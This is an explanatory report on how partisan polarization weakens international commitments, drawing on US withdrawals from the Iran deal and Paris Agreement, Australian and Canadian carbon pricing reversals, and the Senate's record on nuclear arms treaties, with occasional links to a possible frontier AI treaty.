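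According to Myrick, White House officials at first expected moderate Republicans to support a nuclear deal with Iran. Opposition hardened as the Republican presidential primary approached, because candidates and legislators had an incentive to contradict Obama. In September 2015, every Republican senator and four Democrats backed a resolution against the deal. Obama's supporters blocked it with 42 votes, so he could carry out the deal, but Iran could see that only one party supported it.

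The two sides had also made different kinds of concession. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor core with concrete, while Obama suspended sanctions using waivers that a successor could stop renewing. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

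The withdrawal damaged later negotiations too. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) recounts a warning from Wendy Sherman, who had led the American negotiating team, that it gave other countries "less reason to trust Washington on future deals". When Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no future president would leave again, which Biden had no power to give. The missing guarantee was one reason the talks failed, but other disputes also held them up.

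Party conflict explains only part of the case. The deal's critics, including some Democrats, objected that several limits would expire within 10 to 15 years. Trump's own hostility also mattered, and another Republican president might have tried to renegotiate while staying in the deal. By April 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. Myrick wonders whether a deal with support from both parties would have lasted and perhaps prevented the war, but does not claim to know.

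### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Division at home weakened what the United States promised in the Paris Agreement of 2015, even before anyone broke the promise. The agreement commits nearly every country to set targets for its own greenhouse gas emissions. President Obama joined it by executive action because the Senate would not have approved it. In the final hours of the talks, American negotiators also had the word "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission cuts, because a binding duty could have required a Senate vote.

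| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Obama formally joins |
| June 2017 | Trump announces that the country will leave |
| 4 November 2020 | First withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden applies to rejoin on his first day in office; membership resumes in February |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal on his first day back |
| 27 January 2026 | Second withdrawal takes effect |

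The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took more than three years because no country could give notice to leave until three years after the agreement came into force, and withdrawal took another year. The delay kept the United States in the agreement until the day after the 2020 election, but Trump still reversed the policies meant to meet the American target. By the second exit, the three-year bar had passed, so only the one-year notice applied.

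Since the United States joined the Paris Agreement, the presidency has changed parties three times, and each new president has reversed the decision on membership. Trump ordered both exits, so his personal views could explain part of the pattern. But he was also following his party, since 22 Republican senators, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, had urged him to leave in 2017.

In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved without a roll-call vote in 1992. Republicans did support the treaty then, but Senate approval did little to protect it 34 years later. A bipartisan vote shows other countries that both parties support a treaty at the time, but not that they will still support it decades later.

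No other country left the Paris Agreement while the United States was out of it the first time. Almost 200 countries belong to it, and most had their own reasons to stay. If two rivals each hold back only because the other does, an agreement between them would be much less likely to survive one of them leaving.

### What people abroad think of a divided America

Reversals like these suggest that division weakens American promises, but each reversal also had other causes. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of division on opinion because researchers randomly choose which participants hear about it.

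Myrick surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read nothing about American politics. A second read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy (ideological polarization), and a third read that they increasingly dislike each other (affective polarization). Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

Reading about policy disagreement among Americans lowered British respondents' ratings of the United States as a future partner by about 0.2 points. Those respondents were 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that it would be reliable and 5 points less likely to agree that it does what is right in international politics. Reading about Americans' mutual dislike made no clear difference. If the British public is typical, people in other countries worry more about what the next US government will do than about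 how much Americans dislike each other.

Neither text significantly changed beliefs about existing promises. People still tended to expect that the United States would help Britain if its security were threatened, rating that statement 4.7 out of 7 on average. Myrick concludes that polarization harms future partnerships more than current guarantees. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because reading about policy disagreement lowered the rating for American help by 0.13 points, which is not much smaller than 0.2, and each estimate is uncertain by nearly that much. Even in the group that read nothing, most British respondents thought the United States no longer kept its commitments to foreign countries.

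Officials make agreements, so their views matter more than the public's. Myrick, in *Featured Graduate Student Research*, reports a second experiment, with 150 British members of Parliament. The share who felt unsure where American foreign policy would stand in ten years was 10 percentage points higher among those who read about polarization. With so few participants, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, but it is in the same direction as the public survey's result.

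Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, tested a harder case, the promise to defend allies from nuclear attack. In August 2024 they surveyed about 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States. They asked each person to imagine an American government in 2028, and randomly varied which party held the presidency and Congress, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, and whether the public was highly polarized. The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points.

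| Feature of the imagined government | Favourable view of it | Belief that its promise of nuclear protection is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Different parties control the presidency and Congress | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democrats control Congress | +4.1 | No clear effect |
| Democratic president | No clear effect | No clear effect |

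Polarization among ordinary Americans did more damage than any other feature, while the president's party made little difference. One participant wrote that allies might "worry about future shifts in leadership or partisan reversals". A smaller survey in Britain and the United States in June 2025, after Trump returned to office, gave similar results.

These results support the worry that a divided public weakens American promises, but the effect on trust was much smaller than the effect on liking. People can dislike a government and still expect it to defend them. The results also combine Americans' answers with those from the other four countries. Participants read an explicit description of the government just before answering, whereas foreign officials have known for years that Americans are divided.

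### How a rival reacts

In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang found little sign that division in the United States encourages its adversaries to be more aggressive, though American officials often warn that it does. They surveyed 2,046 Chinese adults and gave half of them passages about extreme American polarization, adapted from Chinese media. The passages did not make people favour a more assertive foreign policy or think the United States weaker.

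Myrick and Wang also studied how eight rival countries, including China, Russia and Iran, behaved after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Their hostility towards the United States rose slightly but returned to normal within two weeks. Most of the increase came from statements mocking or criticising American democracy.

A rival that has no wish to attack a country could still refuse to sign an agreement with it. Iran's demand for a guarantee was about whether a concession would be worth making, not whether the United States was weak. Myrick told the Perception Monitor that American polarization could begin to affect Chinese policy if Republicans and Democrats came to differ greatly over China.

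### Whether American voters enforce promises

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political penalty a leader faces at home for backing down. A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would lose the president votes. Party loyalty could remove that penalty, and four experiments on defending South Korea, an American ally since the 1950s, suggest how.

In *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2024), Bäcker-Peral and Park first asked 625 Americans in March 2023 about four imaginary conflicts between South Korea and either China or North Korea. On a scale from −5 to 5, average support for helping South Korea ranged from about 0.5 to 1.2, even though helping would cost American lives or billions of dollars. Republicans' support was about one point lower than Democrats'. Telling people that the United States had signed a defence treaty with South Korea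 did not raise support in either party.

The other three experiments were part of a survey of 1,896 people in December 2021 and January 2022. In one, participants read a news report in which an unnamed expert, Trump or Biden promised to defend South Korea. Compared with the expert's promise, Trump's raised Republican support by more than a point and lowered Democratic support by about 0.3. Biden's raised Democratic support by about 0.4 and did not change Republican support.

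The remaining two used invented social media posts about sending more troops. Posts that criticised South Korea lowered Republican support by about a point, and replacing the milder criticism with the phrase "ripping us off" lowered it by another half point. Democratic support hardly changed. Posts that appealed to American values or to duty towards partners had no clear effect on either party. A president who wants to abandon an ally may therefore be able to reduce the political backlash beforehand by criticising the ally, and defenders of the alliance may struggle to counter that criticism with appeals to duty.

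Other evidence suggests that voters are not so easily led. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down from a threat. But both also accepted the excuse that backing down was in America's interest, which almost any president leaving an agreement can offer. The study was also about a president going back on his own word. Voters may be more forgiving when a president breaks a promise made by a predecessor from the other party, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement.

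### Promises that both parties still support

Most American commitments outlast the administration that made them. The Paris Agreement is an exception, and it fits a former career diplomat's complaint, written for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), that American commitments now "expire at the end of each administration". Friedman (2024) argues that most Democrats and Republicans still support the main principles of early Cold War policy: military strength, defence of allies, trade and work through international institutions. In his account, foreign policy became more divisive because presidents took on new aims, such as slowing climate change, that had never had support from both parties.

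Votes in Congress offer some support for this. A Social Science Research Council essay covers 678 important foreign policy votes between 1991 and 2014. At least 90% of one party opposed at least 90% of the other in only 4% of them. In 56%, at least 90% of each party voted the same way or Congress approved the measure without a recorded count. The figures leave out agreements that presidents never submitted because they expected to lose, and they end before the votes on the Iran deal.

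Support from both parties does not protect an old commitment from a president who opposes it. Friedman noted before the 2024 election that Trump might raise tariffs sharply if he won, although voters in both parties generally favoured free trade. Trump did so in 2025. In his first term, the Senate and the House passed unanimous resolutions supporting NATO, which shows that Congress objected to leaving but not that it could have stopped him.

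In Friedman's view, division mainly prevents new commitments rather than destroying old ones. It could therefore still prevent a treaty on frontier AI, which would be a new commitment and would limit American companies in a way that the Cold War alliances did not.

### When opposition at home helps a negotiator

Disagreement at home can strengthen a president's position in talks. The president can tell the other side that Congress will reject the current terms and ask for better ones. Suppose two countries are dividing gains worth 100. The president would accept 40, but the Senate insists on 55, and the other country would settle for 40 for itself. Without the Senate's demand, the president might get anything from 40 to 60. With it, the other country has to offer at least 55 or get no deal.

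This works only if some achievable offer would satisfy the opposition. If opposition senators would reject even 60, the other country gains nothing by improving its offer. Cotton's letter, which asked Iran for no particular terms, warned that any deal with Obama might not last. That gave Iran a reason to concede less. Opposition also helps only when the deal must actually pass a vote, so presidents who avoid Congress by using executive agreements give up much of this advantage.

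The effect of opposition also depends on timing. A sceptical but persuadable opposition can improve an agreement's terms while they are being negotiated, and its eventual support gives the other country reason to expect the promise to survive an election. Once the agreement is made, an opposition that never accepted it becomes the main threat to it.

That threat is most serious when a foreign government must make a large concession at the start and wait years for the benefits. Suppose it gives up 12 at the start and gains 2 a year for ten years, or 20 in total. American elections take place after two and six years, and each has an even chance of bringing in a party that would leave the agreement for good. The expected benefit is then 4 from the first two years, 4 from the next four and 2 from the last four. The total of 10 is less than 12, so the government should refuse. If it could instead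 give up 1.2 a year and stop whenever the United States left, it would have a reason to agree.

Polarization should matter much less for an established alliance, which already has troops, bases and shared military plans. Both parties have defended the alliance for decades, and a president who left it would have to explain why. Polarization should also matter less for an agreement whose benefits arrive within one presidential term.

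Most of these experiments describe a country that is divided in general, but a foreign government considering a particular agreement can check whether the leaders of both parties have endorsed it. American parties that fight over almost everything else could still make a believable joint promise on AI. A mass movement would therefore do more harm by making one party's leaders unwilling to endorse an agreement than by adding another dispute to a country that others already see as divided.

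## What happened to climate policy in Australia and Canada after the parties split?

In both Australia and Canada, the main parties briefly agreed to charge for greenhouse gas emissions, then fought elections over it. Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014, and Canada stopped charging consumers in 2025. Their international pledges lasted longer, although some of those that survived were easy to keep. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, but neither country has left any other climate treaty.

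The Liberal Party is conservative in Australia but centre-left in Canada. Australia's Liberals govern in a Coalition with the rural National Party, and their main opponent is the centre-left Labor Party. The main opponents of Canada's Liberals are the Conservatives.

### Australia's brief agreement

In October 2007 the Coalition prime minister, John Howard, promised to set up an emissions trading scheme (a cap on emissions with tradable permits) by 2012 if he won re-election. Labor made a similar promise and won the election. Its leader, Kevin Rudd, ratified the Kyoto Protocol that December, which Howard had refused to do.

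Rudd needed votes from outside Labor to pass his scheme in the Senate, which rejected it by 42 votes to 30 in August 2009. *Australian climate change policy to 2015* (Talberg, Hui and Loynes, 2016) cites media reports that the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, then agreed to support an amended version. On 1 December, Liberal members of parliament replaced Turnbull with Tony Abbott by a single vote, and the deal collapsed. The Senate rejected the scheme again the next day.

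The Greens also voted against the bill, because they thought it too weak. Two Liberals had crossed the floor to support it, so the five Greens could have passed it. The scheme therefore failed both because the Liberals changed leader and because a party that wanted stronger action opposed it.

Rudd could have called an early election over the scheme, but in April 2010 he postponed the scheme instead, and Labor replaced him as prime minister two months later. Kellow (2017) finds it hard at first to understand why the issue ended so many political careers when both parties had supported emissions trading in 2009. He writes that it helped bring down Rudd, Turnbull, the earlier Liberal leader Brendan Nelson, and the governments of Howard and Julia Gillard.

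### The carbon price and its repeal

Before the 2010 election, Gillard, Rudd's successor, said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. She then failed to win a majority and needed the support of the Greens, who wanted a carbon price. From July 2012, several hundred large polluters had to pay A$23 for each tonne they emitted. Abbott presented this as a tax and a broken promise, and won the 2013 election after pledging to abolish it.

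Abbott, who had no Senate majority and relied on minor parties, still needed ten months to repeal the carbon tax. The Senate voted repeal down in March 2014 and again on 10 July, then passed it on 17 July, according to a Guardian timeline archived as News Sniffer's *Carbon tax repealed*.

Legal Planet's *Australia’s repeal of its carbon tax* argues that a tax was a clear target because opponents could easily connect it to rising energy costs. Household electricity prices rose 15.3% in the quarter the tax began and fell 5.1% in the quarter it ended. Star Tribune's *Why Australia repealed its carbon tax* attributes most of the earlier increase to spending on infrastructure, and reports widespread doubt about Abbott's claim that repeal would save each household A$550 a year. The fall in prices suggests that the tax had raised bills, but by less than voters might have concluded from the timing.

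The effect on emissions was also modest. The Star Tribune cites an Australian National University estimate that the tax reduced emissions from power generation by 1 to 2%. Talberg and colleagues note that national emissions rose in 2015 for the first time in three years. Over the longer term, they fell from just over 600 million tonnes in 2005 to 445 million in 2021 and then levelled off, according to the Grattan Institute's *a mirage of an energy and climate change policy*. Repeal removed one source of pressure on polluters, but solar and wind power continued to grow.

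Several parts of Gillard's package survived. The University of Melbourne's *Timeline* describes how an "eclectic group of senators" stopped Abbott from abolishing several climate agencies. Households also kept the main tax cuts and higher pensions that Labor introduced to compensate them for the carbon price. Opponents of a policy may therefore find it easier to abolish a charge than the benefits that came with it.

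Abbott also kept Australia's international pledge to cut emissions by 5% from 2000 levels by 2020. To meet it, he replaced the carbon price with a fund that paid for emission cuts. In 2015 his government set a new target of cutting emissions by 26 to 28% from 2005 levels by 2030. Australia joined the Paris Agreement under Turnbull, who had by then returned as Liberal leader and replaced Abbott as prime minister.

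### The Coalition abandons net zero

The Coalition moved closer to Labor again in 2021, when Prime Minister Scott Morrison adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emitted. Labor won office in 2022 and put that target into law, along with a 43% cut in emissions by 2030. After Labor won again by a wide margin in May 2025, the Coalition reconsidered its support for net zero (Chen, 2025, *Australia's conservative Liberal Party abandons net zero policy*). The Nationals dropped the target that November, and the Liberals followed within days.

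In *Affordable and Responsible*, the Liberal Party of Australia blamed Labor for a rise of nearly 40% in power bills and promised to remove both targets from the law. But the party also said it remained committed to the Paris Agreement and would welcome net zero if technology and voluntary markets achieved it. Curtis reports in *Liberal frontbencher Jonno Duniam insists backing away from climate targets doesn’t breach* that Senator Duniam insisted dropping the targets would not breach the agreement. That is debatable, because each new target a country sets under the agreement is supposed to go further than its last one.

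Public demand does not seem to explain why the Liberals changed their policy. The Nightly's *Liberals declare power bills the big battle and lay down gauntlet* reports that the party's director, Andrew Hirst, warned its politicians that most voters wanted action on climate change and treated net zero as shorthand for it. The party had more reason to worry about pressure from its right. One Nation, a populist party, wants to leave the Paris Agreement, and Barnaby Joyce, then a Nationals politician, had already introduced a bill to repeal the net zero laws.

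In 2026 the Coalition, under new leaders in both parties, went further. MacroBusiness' *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing* (2026) lists eight priorities the Coalition announced in September. The Coalition would repeal Labor's climate law, efficiency rules for new cars and the Safeguard Mechanism, which limits emissions from large industrial sites. Abbott's government created the mechanism, and Labor later tightened it. By November the Coalition had put these three repeals into a Scrap Net Zero Bill. *F4CA push back on Coalition pollution bill* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the bill would remove every emissions target. It can't pass while Labor controls the lower house, so it shows what a future government might do rather than a commitment Australia has already broken.

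The dispute has also reached trade policy. In November 2026 the Coalition's foreign affairs spokesman, Ted O'Brien, opposed a trade deal with the European Union because it would legally bind Australia to its Paris commitments. He said this would constrain "the choices of future Australian governments", according to the Lowy Institute's *Coalition’s climate backsliding sells the young short*. Other governments often want an agreement to constrain future governments in this way. Both Coalition parties still say they support staying in the Paris Agreement, and at least one Liberal senator has defended the trade deal's climate clauses.

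### Canada leaves the Kyoto Protocol

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal government and promised to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. The Liberals did little to achieve this, and emissions kept rising. By 2009, emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level.

Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who had opposed the treaty, took office in 2006. In December 2011 they announced that Canada would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would cost about C$14 billion, mostly to buy emission credits from other countries. He also objected that the treaty did not cover the United States or China, the two largest emitters.

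Ratification of the Kyoto Protocol alone was a poor guide to what Canada or Australia would do. Canada formally left the protocol because a different party took power, but the Liberals had already made its Kyoto target nearly impossible to meet. Howard kept Australia out of the protocol for a decade, yet his government said in 2004 that the country was on track to meet its target anyway. That target was generous, allowing emissions to rise 8% above 1990 levels.

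Harper kept a separate, non-binding pledge to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, which matched the American target at the time. The Liberals were back in office when Canada missed its target.

### The campaign against the consumer charge

In 2019 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced a fuel charge, starting at C$20 a tonne of emissions, in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. It returned most of the money to households as a rebate. Large industrial emitters paid under a separate system. Conservative provincial governments challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2021.

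For a short time, both main parties in Canada supported some form of consumer carbon price. In the 2021 election, the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, proposed a lower price than the government's, with the money going into personal accounts for green purchases. He lost, and Conservative members of parliament removed him in early 2022. Pierre Poilievre, who became leader that September, made "axe the tax" his main slogan.

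Inflation was then at its highest in decades. Trudeau weakened his own case in October 2023 by suspending the charge on home heating oil. People use heating oil most in the Atlantic provinces, where the Liberals held many seats. Voters elsewhere could reasonably ask why they still had to pay the charge on gas heating. By 2024 the charge had reached C$80 a tonne, which added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol.

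Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025, and the two leading candidates to replace him both promised to end the consumer charge. The winner, Mark Carney, set it to zero from 1 April, without a vote in Parliament, and won an election four weeks later. Inflation fell from 2.3% in March to 1.7% in April, mainly because the end of the charge and falling world oil prices made petrol cheaper. It is hard to tell how much ending the charge helped Carney, since Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada dominated the campaign.

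The prospect of losing to Poilievre was enough to make Canada's Liberals abandon a climate policy they had defended in the 2019 and 2021 elections. A partisan split can therefore end a commitment while the party that made it is still in power.

The Liberals kept the industrial carbon price, which analysts expected to cut emissions by more than the consumer charge would. Canada also remained in the Paris Agreement, with a pledge to cut emissions to 40–45% below 2005 levels by 2030. Emissions in 2023 were only about 8.5% below 2005 levels, so Canada was already likely to miss its target, and ending the consumer charge made the target harder to reach.

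### Why the rebates did not build support

Trudeau's government expected the rebates to make the charge popular. The parliamentary budget office estimated that about 80% of households would receive more than they paid. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited evidence that carbon tax rebates have increased public support*, tested whether the rebates made the charge more popular. They surveyed 3,313 people in five provinces in February 2019, before the charge began, and returned to the same people four times. By May 2020, 899 had answered all five surveys.

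Support hardly moved. In Ontario it ended within two percentage points of where it had started, and in Saskatchewan it rose by five points, to only 32%. Party mattered far more than whether people received a rebate:

| Support for carbon pricing, May 2020 | Liberal supporters | Conservative supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 75% | 32% |
| Saskatchewan | 81% | 13% |

Many people had not noticed the rebate, which arrived as a credit on their tax returns. Just after the first payments, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received it. Respondents also underestimated its size, guessing an average of C$149 in Ontario, where the true average was C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, where it was C$444.

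Telling people the size of their rebate did not change their support for the charge. Mildenberger and colleagues showed half of 605 respondents a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they also became more likely to think it did not cover what they paid, a change concentrated among Conservatives.

Switzerland, the only other country with such rebates, had similar problems despite a less heated debate. It had paid them since 2008 as a discount on health insurance, but in a survey of 1,050 residents, only 12% knew that any of the tax revenue went back to the public. Showing people the discount modestly raised their support for the existing tax, but not their support for raising the tax, even by a small amount.

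The Canadian experiment tested the effect of telling people about the rebates, so it does not show whether support for the charge would have been lower without them. It also ended before the government made the payments more visible. The researchers suggested mailing cheques in an interview published by the Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), a Canadian research group. Canada began paying people directly every three months in 2022 and later put the word "carbon" in the payment's name. The consumer charge still ended less than three years after the direct payments began. More visible payments were not enough to protect it, but inflation and the rising charge make it hard to tell whether they helped.

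### Domestic policies and international pledges

The record of the two countries since 2009 is mixed:

| Reversal | Who made it | What ended, or would end | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2009–10 | Opposition under a new leader; Labor then postponed the scheme | Planned emissions trading | Kyoto membership; 2020 target |
| Canada, 2011 | Conservatives, after replacing the Liberals | Kyoto membership | Weaker 2020 pledge |
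| Australia, 2014 | Coalition, after replacing Labor | Carbon price | 2020 target; climate agencies |
| Canada, April 2025 | Liberals, who had created the policy | Consumer carbon charge | Industrial price; Paris membership and target |
| Australia, 2025–26 | Coalition, in opposition | Would end targets, industrial limits and car rules | Labor's laws; Coalition still backs Paris membership |

Canada in 2011 was the only case in which a government left an agreement. Governments had less to gain at home from leaving the other agreements, because voters did not see those pledges on their bills and each country could choose its own target and how to meet it. Abbott could abolish the carbon price and still claim to be keeping Australia's promise. An agreement to limit frontier AI would probably offer less of this flexibility. If it prohibited certain training runs, a government that stopped enforcing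 the prohibition at home would also be breaking its international commitment.

Australia's and Canada's membership of the Paris Agreement has been stable compared with that of the United States, which has left twice. But a rival deciding whether to restrain its own companies would care more about what the other country does than about whether it stays in an agreement. Judged by what it has done, Canada's record is much worse than it looks in the table.

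Talberg and colleagues also warn against attributing every policy change to the party in power. Both Labor and Liberal governments in Australia advanced climate policy at some times and weakened it at others.

### Energy costs, resource industries and leadership contests

Energy costs help explain when voters turned against carbon prices, but not why the parties first divided. Turnbull lost the Liberal leadership more than two years before any Australian company paid the carbon price. In Canada, Conservative opposition to the charge was strong in 2019, well before inflation surged. High bills made an existing party argument more persuasive. The rebate study found that people's beliefs about costs also mattered, apart from the costs themselves.

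Australia exports large amounts of coal and gas, and Alberta and Saskatchewan depend heavily on oil and gas. In *The fall (and rise) of carbon pricing in Australia*, Bailey, MacGill and colleagues count Australia's carbon-intensive economy and flaws in the design of Rudd's scheme among the major obstacles it faced. These industries gave conservative politicians a lasting reason to oppose strict policies. But they were just as important in 2007, when both Australian parties promised emissions trading, so they can't explain the timing of the split.

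Leadership contests are the explanation that best fits the timing. Turnbull and O'Toole each moved a conservative party towards a carbon price, and each lost the leadership to someone less willing to compromise. O'Toole had also just lost an election, so climate policy was only one of the complaints against him. Both had gone further than many of their parties' politicians wanted. A foreign government that sees the leaders of both parties endorse an agreement would still need to know whether the rest of each party agrees.

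### The part played by mass campaigns

A mass climate movement did not cause the party split in either country. Liberal politicians ended the Australian deal in a party meeting, and Harper already opposed the Kyoto Protocol before he became prime minister. Both countries had large climate marches in September 2019, long after these events. The following month, Canadian voters re-elected the Liberal government, which kept its new carbon charge in place.

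One Australian protest may have backfired. Before the May 2019 election, the former Greens leader Bob Brown led a convoy of anti-coal activists into Queensland's mining regions, where Labor then lost many votes. Some Labor politicians blamed Brown, but Labor had also been unclear about whether it supported a new coal mine there, so its losses do not show how much damage the convoy did.

The campaigns that most clearly affected policy were against carbon prices, and party leaders ran them. Abbott spoke at a rally against the carbon tax outside Parliament in 2011, and Poilievre held "axe the tax" rallies across Canada. Both leaders could turn public anger into votes for a party that promised repeal. Supporters of carbon prices had to defend an immediate cost for a benefit that was distant and hard to see, and supporters of limits on AI would have the same difficulty.

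Activists on both sides now use the split to raise money and support. Labor and Climate 200, which funds independent candidates, sent fundraising emails as soon as the Liberals dropped net zero, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor makes hay as Coalition abandons net-zero pledge* (2025). The Liberal Party of Australia's *The Coalition will stop activists running Australia's resources projects and prosperity* (2026) accused activists of trying to ruin the resources industry.

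Campaigners have also tried to reach conservatives through people they might trust. Farmers for Climate Action, whose members come from the rural communities the Nationals represent, opposed the Scrap Net Zero Bill and invited Coalition politicians to see the damage from drought, fire and flood. The group answered the Coalition's cost-of-living argument by saying that a worsening climate was raising food and insurance prices. The Coalition had introduced the bill anyway, while competing with One Nation for conservative votes.

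## What kept nuclear arms control partly bipartisan?

Nuclear arms treaties resemble an agreement on frontier AI more closely than climate treaties do. Countries in the Paris Agreement choose their own targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, accepted limits that made sense only if the other side also kept to them. Most of these nuclear treaties passed the Senate easily. Democrats supported them whichever party held the presidency, and Republicans supported them when a Republican had signed them. Democratic presidents had to win over hawks, politicians who put more weight on military strength against rivals, and usually tried to by promising to buy more weapons.

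### How the Senate voted

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. The table shows 11 of them. At least 90% of each party's senators voted for each of the other four.

| Agreement and year signed | What it did or would have done | President who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
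| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests above ground | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Restricted the spread of nuclear weapons | Johnson (Democrat) | 83–15 | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Limited missile defences | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Limited new long-range missiles | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 100% |
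| SALT II, 1979 | Limited missiles, bombers and warheads | Carter (Democrat) | No vote | – |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated medium-range land-based missiles | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I, 1991 | Cut long-range weapons | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 | 88% |
| START II, 1993 | Further cuts, which never took effect | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 87–4 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Banned all nuclear tests | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
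| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Cut deployed warheads | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Cut deployed warheads further | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 32% |

At least 83% of Democrats supported every agreement that came to a vote. At least 88% of Republicans supported each agreement that a Republican president had signed, but their support varied widely when a Democrat had signed. At least three quarters of Republicans voted for the two treaties of the 1960s, although Nixon, a Republican, was already president when the Senate considered the second. Only 7% voted for the complete test ban in 1999, which did not win even a simple majority in the Senate.

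Of the 15 agreements, the Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democratic presidents signed. With so few cases, Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between the two success rates. They argue that presidents of the two parties differed in what they had to give up to get the votes.

### Why senators doubt a dove

Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism, then visited communist China in 1972. His trip gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. People trust a hawk who makes peace, because a hawk would not do so unless it was safe. A dove, who puts less weight on military strength, might make peace too readily. Foreign leaders can see the advantage too. Goldfien recounts in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that Mao Zedong told Nixon he "preferred rightists".

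Kreps and colleagues think a dove could also have gone to China, but would have had to make more concessions. They use the term "ratification premium" for the concessions, usually extra defence spending, that a dovish president makes to win support for an arms treaty.

The model has three main actors. The president negotiates the treaty and knows whether the rival will keep it. The pivotal senator, whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority, does not know this. The endorser is another senator who knows as much as the president and can publicly support the treaty or refuse to. The endorser is typically a defence specialist and more hawkish than most colleagues.

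All three weigh military strength against other uses of the country's resources. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and the rival spends a share *r*, a politician's satisfaction is:

(1 − *m*) + *γ* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what is left for everything else. The second part is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over, multiplied by *γ* (gamma), which measures how hawkish the politician is. In an appendix, Kreps and colleagues calculate a politician's ideal level of military spending as √(*γr*) − *r*.

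Suppose the country spends 30% and the rival spends 10%. A hawk with a *γ* of 1.6 thinks 30% is exactly right, while a dove with a *γ* of 0.9 would prefer 20%, even if the rival cut nothing.

A president who wants to cut spending anyway might sign a treaty with a rival who is going to cheat, so the pivotal senator learns little from that president's assurance that the treaty is safe. A hawkish president would want the cuts only if the rival was also cutting, so a hawk's signature is evidence that the rival can be trusted.

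### A treaty with and without a side payment

Suppose the pivotal senator would accept cuts of up to 30% if the rival were certain to comply, and the endorser would accept up to 20%. The president wants cuts of 40% and would gladly cut 30% even if the rival cheated. These numbers are invented, but the outcomes follow from the model.

The president cannot get a 40% cut because the senator would reject it on any terms. A 20% cut is safe. The endorser supports it if the rival can be trusted, and the senator takes that support as proof that the rival can be trusted and approves the treaty.

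A president who proposes a cut of more than 20% risks losing the senator's vote. The endorser thinks such a cut is too deep and refuses to support it even if the rival is honest, so the senator can no longer learn anything about the rival from the refusal. Suppose the senator thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will comply, but needs to be 80% sure to accept a 25% cut. If the president would propose that treaty whatever the rival intended, the senator learns nothing from the proposal either, stays at 60% and votes no.

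In one possible equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning), the senator approves the 25% cut only some of the time. Defeat is embarrassing, so a president who knows the rival will cheat sometimes does not propose the treaty. If such a president proposes it 37.5% of the time, a proposal raises the senator's confidence that the treaty is good to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375), or exactly 80%. At that level the senator is equally willing to approve or reject the treaty, so an honest president with a good treaty may lose.

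A side payment removes that risk. The president offers the endorser something valuable, such as a new bomber, for supporting the 25% cut. The senator can see that the president bought the endorsement but can still believe it, because the endorser would charge more to support an unsafe treaty. If the endorser's price is $30 billion when the rival is honest and $80 billion when it cheats, the senator can infer from a $30 billion price that the rival is honest. At $80 billion, the senator would reject the treaty.

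| President's proposal | Endorser, if the rival is honest | Pivotal senator |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 20%, no payment | Supports it | Approves |
| Cut of more than 20% and up to 30%, no payment | Refuses | Approves only some of the time |
| The same cut, with a large enough payment | Supports it | Approves |
| Cut of 40% | – | Rejects |

A larger cut requires a larger payment, so the president will not always go as far as 30%. Kreps and colleagues show that the best offer is the cut preferred by someone whose hawkishness is halfway between the president's and the endorser's, if that cut is between 20% and 30%. The president may also decide that the payment is too large and take the gamble instead.

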